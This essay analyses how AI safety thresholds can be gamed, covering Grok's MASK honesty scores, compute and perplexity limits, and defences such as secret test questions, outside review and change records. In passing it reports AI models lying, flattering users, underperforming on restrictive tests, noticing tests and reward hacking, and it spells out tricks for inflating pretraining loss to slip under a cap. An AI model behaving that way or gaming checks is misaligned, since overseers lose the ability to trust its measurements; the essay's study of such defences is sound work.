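### Why a narrow pass isn't proof of gaming

Grok 4.1's rate of 49% looks suspicious beside a limit of 50%. But if xAI used all 1,000 questions once, the 95% confidence interval is

0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) = 0.49 ± 0.031

or about 46% to 52%. The model's true rate on questions of this kind could be on either side of the limit. Even a model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about one time in four. To be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 50%, xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or less.

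A score of 49% is therefore a weak pass, but a company that does nothing improper will sometimes get one. If its models usually score in the 40s, some will land just under 50%.

The spread of scores doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers could detect bunching in hospital waiting times because they had data on millions of patients, but xAI's cards for these models give only eight scores on the original test, including the two for Grok 4 Fast with the extra instruction. Five were within 10 percentage points of the limit, and four of those were below it. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, at least four of the five would be below it by chance about one time in five. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because four of the five scores come from just two models. xAI also published two scores well above the limit, which a company trying to fake a pass would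 be unlikely to do.

Selective reporting would be much better evidence. Suppose a model's true rate is 51%, and the developer tries five independent versions of the test and publishes only the lowest score. The chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − 0.75^5

or about 76%, compared with 25% for a single attempt. A developer could gain even more by choosing the right system prompt. One short instruction changed Grok 4 Fast's rate by 26 points, about eight times the margin of error. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the prompt that its customers actually got, which counts in its favour. A full record of the runs, with the prompts and the versions of the model, would show whether a company threw away bad results or stopped testing as soon as it got a good one.

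Testing models on new questions would also help. If a model lied on 49% of MASK's questions but on 65% of similar ones its developer had never seen, the developer had probably trained it to do well on the test without making it much more honest. SpecBench makes the same comparison between visible and hidden tests of a program.

Sycophancy, a related measure with no limit, is the rate at which a model adopts a user's wrong answer. It rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. xAI reported that honesty training had reduced lying, but Grok 4.1 still lied more often than Grok 4. A company working hard to improve its MASK score would probably have done better. The figures look more like a product slipping towards a lenient limit because nobody had much reason to keep it further away, much as English ambulance services seem to have let performance slip towards their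 75% target.

Honest mistakes can also look like gaming. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had used only the English prompts from a set covering six languages. It disclosed the error and warned that the new results weren't comparable with the old ones. If a critic had found the mistake first, it might have looked like a deliberate attempt to make the test easier. A low score may not be the developer's doing, because AI models can underperform on tests whose results would restrict them.

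Test data can show that a score overstates a model's safety, but proving intent usually requires internal records of who proposed a change, when, and what results they had already seen. A company is much less open to suspicion if it adopts a new marking rule before testing a model than if it does so after a bad score. xAI could resolve some of the doubt about MASK-Rectified without releasing such records by marking Grok 4.1's old answers under the new rule and publishing the result.

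## Limits on a single training number: compute and perplexity

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had to judge whether one of their own rules applied to a model, and each had a stake in the answer. A limit on computing power mostly avoids this problem. The developer only has to count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and it can estimate the number before training starts. A common formula is

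C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word. If a model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, C is about 2.4 × 10^25.

That is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the one in California's SB 53. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

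These compute thresholds determine which developers have duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and a harmless model can exceed them. A false alarm therefore creates some paperwork, but a miss could leave a dangerous model outside the rules. Counting operations has much the same weakness as the 50-line limit that McCabe criticised, because it measures the size of the training run, not the model it produces.

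### How ability grows below the line

Better training methods are one reason for misses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, the number of operations needed will fall below the EU's line as well.

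On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

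Later training is another reason. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, to improve it at tasks such as programming. California counts these operations too, but they may add more ability than the same number of operations used to train a bigger model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but doesn't prove it.

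A finished model also does better when it gets more computing power during use, which a limit on training does not count. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time. With 100 independent attempts and a way to check whether each one worked, its chance of at least one success is about 99%. Attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, even though McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and so favour rich ones. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts the leading models near 10^27 operations, at least ten times the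 figure for most of this year's Claude models. An adviser can be wrong by that much because companies usually keep these figures secret. His worry about small companies is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's could exempt them. The bigger problem is that a 10^25 threshold would soon be outdated. If efficiency triples every year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress.

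### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different number, which takes better training methods into account. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The developer then tests it on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them. In symbols,

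L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens and each p is one of the probabilities. L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and the perplexity itself is e^L. Lower values mean better predictions.

Suppose the test text is "good morning" and each word is one token. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and then gives "morning" a probability of 0.5. The loss is

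−(ln 0.1 + ln 0.5) / 2 ≈ 1.50

and the perplexity is about 4.5, as if the model had been choosing between four or five equally likely words each time. If a better model gives "morning" a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to 1.26 and the perplexity to 3.5.

Understanding the mathematics or the code helps a model predict the last line of a proof or the next step in a program. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should therefore use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

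Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning starts, and so before the model has learned to act as an agent. It can keep falling for a long time, unlike an exam score, which stops rising once models get full marks. If a new method makes pretraining more efficient, the loss reflects the improvement, but a count of operations doesn't.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a private sample of the company's code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Pachocki then proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's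 chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The nearest thing to a number is a forecast quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

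Models may soon reach that range. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months, and a fall to 0.68 would take four. At the old rate, the same falls would have taken about one and a half and two and a half years. The faster rate comes from less than a year of data, but if it is even roughly right, developers have very little time to agree on a first limit in that range.

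Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* by proposing "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure but again set no value. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and as human abilities grew.

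Downes (2026) saw this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary on the statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. That seems a little harsh, since a limit that rises only after a developer has met a stated condition can still restrain that developer. But so far nobody has written down either the limit or the condition.

A specific loss threshold would also be hard to justify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A loss of 0.70, like a percentile, isn't tied to any particular danger.

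### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these figures from his article:

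| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

An agreement never to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored over 10 points higher than the first. Losses can't be compared between the two companies because each used its own test text. AECI scores aren't strictly comparable between them either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models as available to the public. Neither problem affects Kaplan's main point, which depends on comparing models from the same company.

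The second drawback is that developers can raise the loss without making the finished model much worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) shrinks towards the end of training, adding other training goals, and letting the format of the test text drift from the format the model was trained on. A developer might do any of these for innocent reasons. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a higher one costs the company almost nothing. By contrast, the company could lower its score on a test of ability only by selling a worse product or lying about the result. This is an unusual case of Goodhart's law, because the developer wants the number to look bad.

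A crude trick shows how cheap this can be. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 and the lowest permitted value is 0.70. The developer adds a nonsense token that never occurs in real text and makes the model give it 1% of the probability every time. Every other probability shrinks to 99% of what it was, so the loss rises by

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01

and the model passes. When people use the model, the developer blocks the nonsense token and gets the original model back. An auditor who could inspect the model would catch this at once, but might struggle to prove that an odd learning rate was deliberate.

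Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known set of text. But Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Both may be right, since even a fairly robust measure is easy to sabotage if nobody outside the company checks how it trained the model.

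Honest companies can also get different numbers for equally good predictions, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second company splits "morning" into "morn" and "ing", and its model gives the whole phrase the same probability as the first model did, 0.1 × 0.5. The negative logarithms still add up to 3.0, but the company divides by three tokens instead of two, so its loss is 1.0 instead of 1.5. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment was not hard. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

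The third drawback Kaplan describes is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller, cheaper base model and then reward it much more intensively. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of different tasks, and if the reward for one of them is flawed, intensive training can encourage reward hacking.

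His evidence for this is weaker than for the other two. Anthropic put four of its recent models through an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. The scores improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledged that the result was preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing tests and may have behaved better for that reason. The four models also went into later training as one batch, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of a stronger base model. Anthropic would need to give the same base model different amounts of reinforcement learning to test Kaplan's claim.

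Stronger pretraining has its own risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepted this but argued that the monitoring models will get stronger too. He judged it riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Nobody has measured either risk well, so OpenAI could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

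### How much a cap would slow progress

Even if every developer respected a cap on pretraining, their models would keep improving. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated by how much. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After measuring how well their base models predicted recent text and adjusting for differences in tokens, Ivanov fitted the equation

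score = a + b × L + c × t

where the score is the model's result on Epoch AI's index, L is the loss of its base model and t is its release date. The value of c shows how fast ability rises when the loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first by the second gives 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

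If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best score would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. At the ends of the interval, progress would continue at about a third or three quarters of its normal speed. Ivanov doesn't think this objection is decisive, because half speed may still be much better than full speed.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that newer models train on more code, so OpenAI's figures, which come from a test on code, could exaggerate the models' general improvement. Ivanov's results count against this criticism because they were similar for code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

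Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially under a cap. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would move people and computing power to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and ability might rise faster than 52% of the usual rate. But those methods might soon run out of easy gains without better base models to build on. Open-weight developers can also copy techniques from stronger closed models, and they would have less to copy if the cap held those models back too. A sample of nineteen models over 18 months can't show which effect would be larger.

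OpenAI's history suggests that how much a cap would slow a developer changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models became far more capable. A cap just below GPT-4's level would have slowed it very little. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again, so a cap might now matter much more.

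Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also keep looking for better training methods while they waited at the limit. Once they met the condition for going further, they could apply all those methods at once, and their models' abilities might jump. Stein-Perlman therefore wants to limit AI research itself, preferably by capping computing power, and not just the resulting models. Kaplan's article gives this some support. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run, but he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

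### An early warning

Most of these objections are to using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki didn't propose, since he also wrote of "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside tests of finished models. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one metric among several, and that at first the trend within one company's models matters more than comparisons between companies.

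A company could, for example, promise to run extra safety tests before it begins reinforcement learning on any base model with a clearly lower loss than its previous one. It would have much less reason to cheat than under a cap, because a low loss would mean more testing rather than having to stop.

Anthropic's figures suggest that such a warning might catch some gains in ability and miss others. Its strongest internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and scored 6.9 points higher on the AECI. A rule based on loss would have flagged that model before anyone had tested its abilities. But the same rule would have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 7.6 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet with no visible change in loss. A fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model early, but models still need testing when loss holds steady.

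## Ways to make thresholds harder to game

A company has little reason to cheat on a threshold that only triggers more testing. Most tripwires require more than that, so they need some protection against gaming. No defence blocks all four ways of gaming a threshold: changing only what the metric counts, changing how it is measured, changing what is in scope, and changing the limit.

| Defence | What it blocks | Main cost |
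|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | changes to the measurement | access to company secrets |
| Secret test questions | changing only what the metric counts | nobody else can check the questions |
| Paired metrics | changing only what the metric counts, sometimes changes of scope | more work and more false alarms |
| Graded responses | nothing directly, but can make all four less rewarding | earlier action on weaker evidence |
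| Full results instead of pass or fail | selective or altered measurement | some loss of secrecy |
| Public record of changes | nothing directly, but exposes changes to measurement, scope and limit | very little |

### Outside measurement

Outside reviewers faced a hard case in 2026 when assessing Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

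METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This didn't overturn the company's verdict, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. But the public learned from the review how close the call was, which Anthropic's own wording had not conveyed.

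The main drawback of outside assessment is that a company has to show outsiders its secrets, and it will want to control what they repeat. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means readers have to take the verdict on trust. The published part was still useful. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later, though it based this on forecasts and had already warned investors that it might be about to happen.

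Reviewers also need to be free to publish bad news. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a veto can influence what reviewers write even if nobody uses it. The reviewers also worked only from the company's own report, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't have found a result that it left out.

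Checking a company's figures is therefore weaker than taking new measurements. The survey of English emergency patients contradicted the hospitals' official waiting times without relying on the hospitals' records. The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with access much like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them.

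### Secret questions

Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so a tester could split 1,000 honesty questions at random, publish only half and compare the model's scores on the two halves. With 500 questions in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points, so a gap of 5 would prove little, but a score 11 points higher on the published half would suggest that the model had been trained on those questions.

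Secret test questions may not stay secret once they are used. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every question an outsider sends, so the tester needs new questions for each round. Other researchers can't check secret questions for mistakes, and faulty tests are fairly common. A model may also detect a test even when the questions are new. Secrecy can't stop a company from dropping the test or moving the threshold.

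### Mutation testing and other pairs

Another defence is to add a second metric that gets worse when somebody games the first. Mutation testing provides one for test coverage. A tool makes many small changes to a program, called mutants. In an age check, for instance, it might replace "at least 18" with "more than 18". It then runs the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, they would probably miss a similar mistake by a programmer. Inozemtseva and Holmes planted their faults in much the same way. One useful score is

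test strength = mutants caught / mutants in the lines that the tests run

Suppose a program has 1,000 lines and one mutant in each. The tests run 760 lines and catch 608 of the 760 mutants there, so coverage is 76% and test strength is 80%. To reach 80% coverage, a programmer adds tests that run another 40 lines but check nothing. Test strength falls to 608 / 800, or 76%. If the programmer instead writes proper tests that catch 32 of the 40 new mutants, coverage and test strength are both 80%. A quality gate that requires 80% on both would block the tests that check nothing and accept the proper ones.

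Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. If the tests take two minutes, running them on 5,000 mutants one after another takes about a week. A team can cut this time by mutating only the lines that a programmer has just changed. Somebody also has to set aside the mutants that don't change the program's behaviour, because no test could catch them.

Mutation testing can be gamed too. A test that records the program's current output and fails if it changes will catch many mutants, even if that output is wrong. Such tests are still better than empty ones because they warn the team when behaviour changes.

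Pairing also suits safety indicators. On MASK, a model that dodges every question has a dishonesty rate of 0%, so xAI could have combined its limit on lies with a minimum share of honest answers. In health care, a limit on delayed follow-up appointments might have protected existing eye patients at an English hospital that was concentrating on new patients. But choosing the second metric requires predicting how people will game the first, and each extra limit brings its own false alarms.

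### Smaller steps

Graded responses reduce the temptation to game a threshold instead of blocking a particular trick. Suppose a score of 50% on a hacking test forces a developer to delay a model, at a cost of $90 million. A regulator could replace this with three responses that cost $30 million each: closer monitoring at 30%, restricted access at 40% and a shorter delay at 50%. A model that reaches 50% still costs the developer $90 million in total. This is what the developer saves by shifting the score down by two points:

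| True score | Reported score | Saving with one response | Saving with three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 29% | $0 | $30 million |
| 41% | 39% | $0 | $30 million |
| 45% | 43% | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | 49% | $90 million | $30 million |

Whether three smaller responses deter gaming better than a single one depends on the cost of cheating. If a two-point shift costs the equivalent of $50 million, including the risk of getting caught, gaming pays at 51% under the single response and never pays under the three smaller ones. If it costs only $20 million, gaming pays under both schemes, and the three smaller responses give the developer three thresholds to game instead of one.

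The average temptation doesn't change at all. If a model's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 60%, the chance that it lands less than two points above a step is 5% with one step and 15% with three. The average saving from a two-point shift is then

0.05 × $90 million = 0.15 × $30 million = $4.5 million

Smaller steps therefore work only if crossing each one gains too little to make cheating worthwhile. A regulator can also remove the steps altogether. In the example of the English hospital fines, the hospital was permitted 50 late patients, and the 51st brought a fine of $15,300. If the hospital had been fined only for late patients beyond the 50, the fine would have been $300, and hurrying one more patient would have saved only that amount.

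With three responses instead of one, the developer has to spend money sooner. A model with a true score of 45% would cost the developer nothing under the single response but $60 million under the three, and much of that would be wasted if models are harmless below 50%. There is little direct evidence that grading the responses reduces gaming. Karnofsky's account of the pressure around a threshold that could force a pause suggests that large steps are a problem, but nobody seems to have compared large and small steps for AI. Anthropic says in its current policy that it may make sense to add thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

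### Publishing all the results

Reporting only a pass or fail hides evidence of gaming. Researchers found the spikes in hospital and ambulance times only because they had the full spread of results, not just whether a service had met its 75% target.

AI developers release too few models for anyone to look for a spike in scores near a threshold, but they can publish every run of a test, with its prompts and the number of questions. A developer that ran a test five times could then no longer report only the lowest score.

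Publishing the number can help even when there is only one. Readers who see 1.97 instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" can tell that a small error could turn the pass into a fail. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company can still invent or omit results, so publishing works best when an outsider can check that the list of results is complete.

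### A record of every change

A public record of changes shows outsiders when a company has moved a threshold, though it can't stop the company from moving it. A software team can keep such a record with little extra work by storing its thresholds in the same version history as its code. Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy with a list of changes, and several entries describe threshold changes that readers might otherwise have missed.

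In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, the one with the 50% trigger, so that reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In the same update, it also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and said the short interval had led to rushed work.

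In the more important entry, for May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard so that it no longer covered skilled insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month it came into force.

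In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. Under the revision, steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would have been without them. The company argued that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and that steady progress isn't evidence of this. The revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold.

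None of these entries proves gaming, and each has a plausible explanation. The record would be more useful if it also listed the test results the company had seen when it proposed each change. Adding them would take little work, although the company might have to redact some.

### Judgement instead of triggers

All these defences make sense only if a trigger is worth protecting. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, instead drops the commitment to pause and relies more on the company's judgement, which Anthropic has to explain in public.

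Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It estimates the overall risk and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if the company believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk.

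The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and the deadline of January 1, 2027, and reports that Anthropic met the goal on October 6. Keeping the old wording makes it harder to quietly lower a goal, though Anthropic still decides whether it has met one.

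Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments invite gaming because nobody can predict which safeguards will matter in a few years, and a company that binds itself to the wrong ones will try to satisfy the rule's wording rather than its purpose. He believes a public goal still motivates people, because missing it embarrasses them and annoys their managers. He accepts that the policy can't force a company to write good reports, but he hopes outsiders will compare the reports and push companies to match the best ones.

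Graded responses, taken to the extreme, would attach only very mild consequences to a bad result, so the company would have very little reason to hide it. But the result would then do little to protect anyone unless the people who read it could make the company act.

GovAI published a mixed verdict by two of its researchers, whose first reaction was rather negative. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report that describes a high risk and then justifies going ahead would cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

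The researchers became more positive about the new policy after studying the details, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using that clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. The researchers concluded that being honest about constraints is better than leaving a promise in place that nobody will follow. But they thought the company could have added commitments that were easy to meet, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and they complained that it would still be "grading its own homework".

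The obvious objection is that nothing then binds the company. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and thinks it came true.

A few commitments remain. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay development as needed if three conditions hold: it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the automated research threshold; it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection, and to delay if necessary until it does. Both promises to delay depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic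 acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. They might therefore never take effect, even in a situation they were meant for.

Disclosure has worked better than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits he was wrong to doubt the reports, because the August one revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic could have withheld. This praise depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. The report is also 186 pages long, so few people will read it closely enough to put pressure on the company.

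External review is meant to guard against omissions, but unless asked, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. It isn't clear whether the November declaration meets the first condition, because it relied on the pace of progress and expectations about future models. In an assessment dated a day earlier, Anthropic said its newest model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily.

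### A delay that no threshold triggered

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models and wanted time to reach that standard. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

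The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, because the company chose it without any duty to pause. As far as anyone outside knows, the old commitment never stopped a training run in more than two years.

Outsiders can't verify a voluntary delay without knowing the original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If Anthropic had published a rule that pretraining could begin only after the company passed a particular security test, an auditor could have checked whether it had passed.

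Six weeks may also be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If that is right, the delay shows that a company can choose to wait a few weeks, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required years.

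### Standards written by outsiders

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. She argues that better auditing isn't enough, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will usually find that it complied.

Her model is American accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit body of experts, writes the rules for company accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board, and independent auditors check whether companies follow the rules. A company that dislikes its results can't rewrite the rules before publishing its accounts. A similar system for AI would prevent companies from changing the limit, and from making many changes of scope, more firmly than any defence they run themselves.

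Having outside experts set the threshold wouldn't stop companies from gaming the metric. Under one test in the old American accounting rules, a company had to record a lease much like a purchase if the value of its payments was at least 90% of the value of the property. Companies arranged leases just below 90%. The accounting standards board later replaced the figure with "substantially all", although it still lets companies use 90% as a guide. Outside experts therefore face the same choice between a precise limit that people can aim for and a vague one open to argument.

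Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to write good standards, so technologists should take the lead. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical details. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets" would leave those details to licensed private bodies, which would compete to develop methods for achieving outcomes the government chooses. Competition might produce better tests, but companies could choose the most lenient body. The government would need to be willing to take away licences, and judging when to do so requires some of the expertise that the scheme is meant to supply.

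Anthropic's policy favours something similar in the long run, with third parties deciding whether each developer's argument for safety is good enough. No institution existed to do this when Gallagher wrote in 2026, and the White House's proposals that March would have overridden state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks. The administration has since moved some way towards outside scrutiny. Amodei says that its later accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. These would give outsiders a better view of the measurements, but companies would still write the limits.
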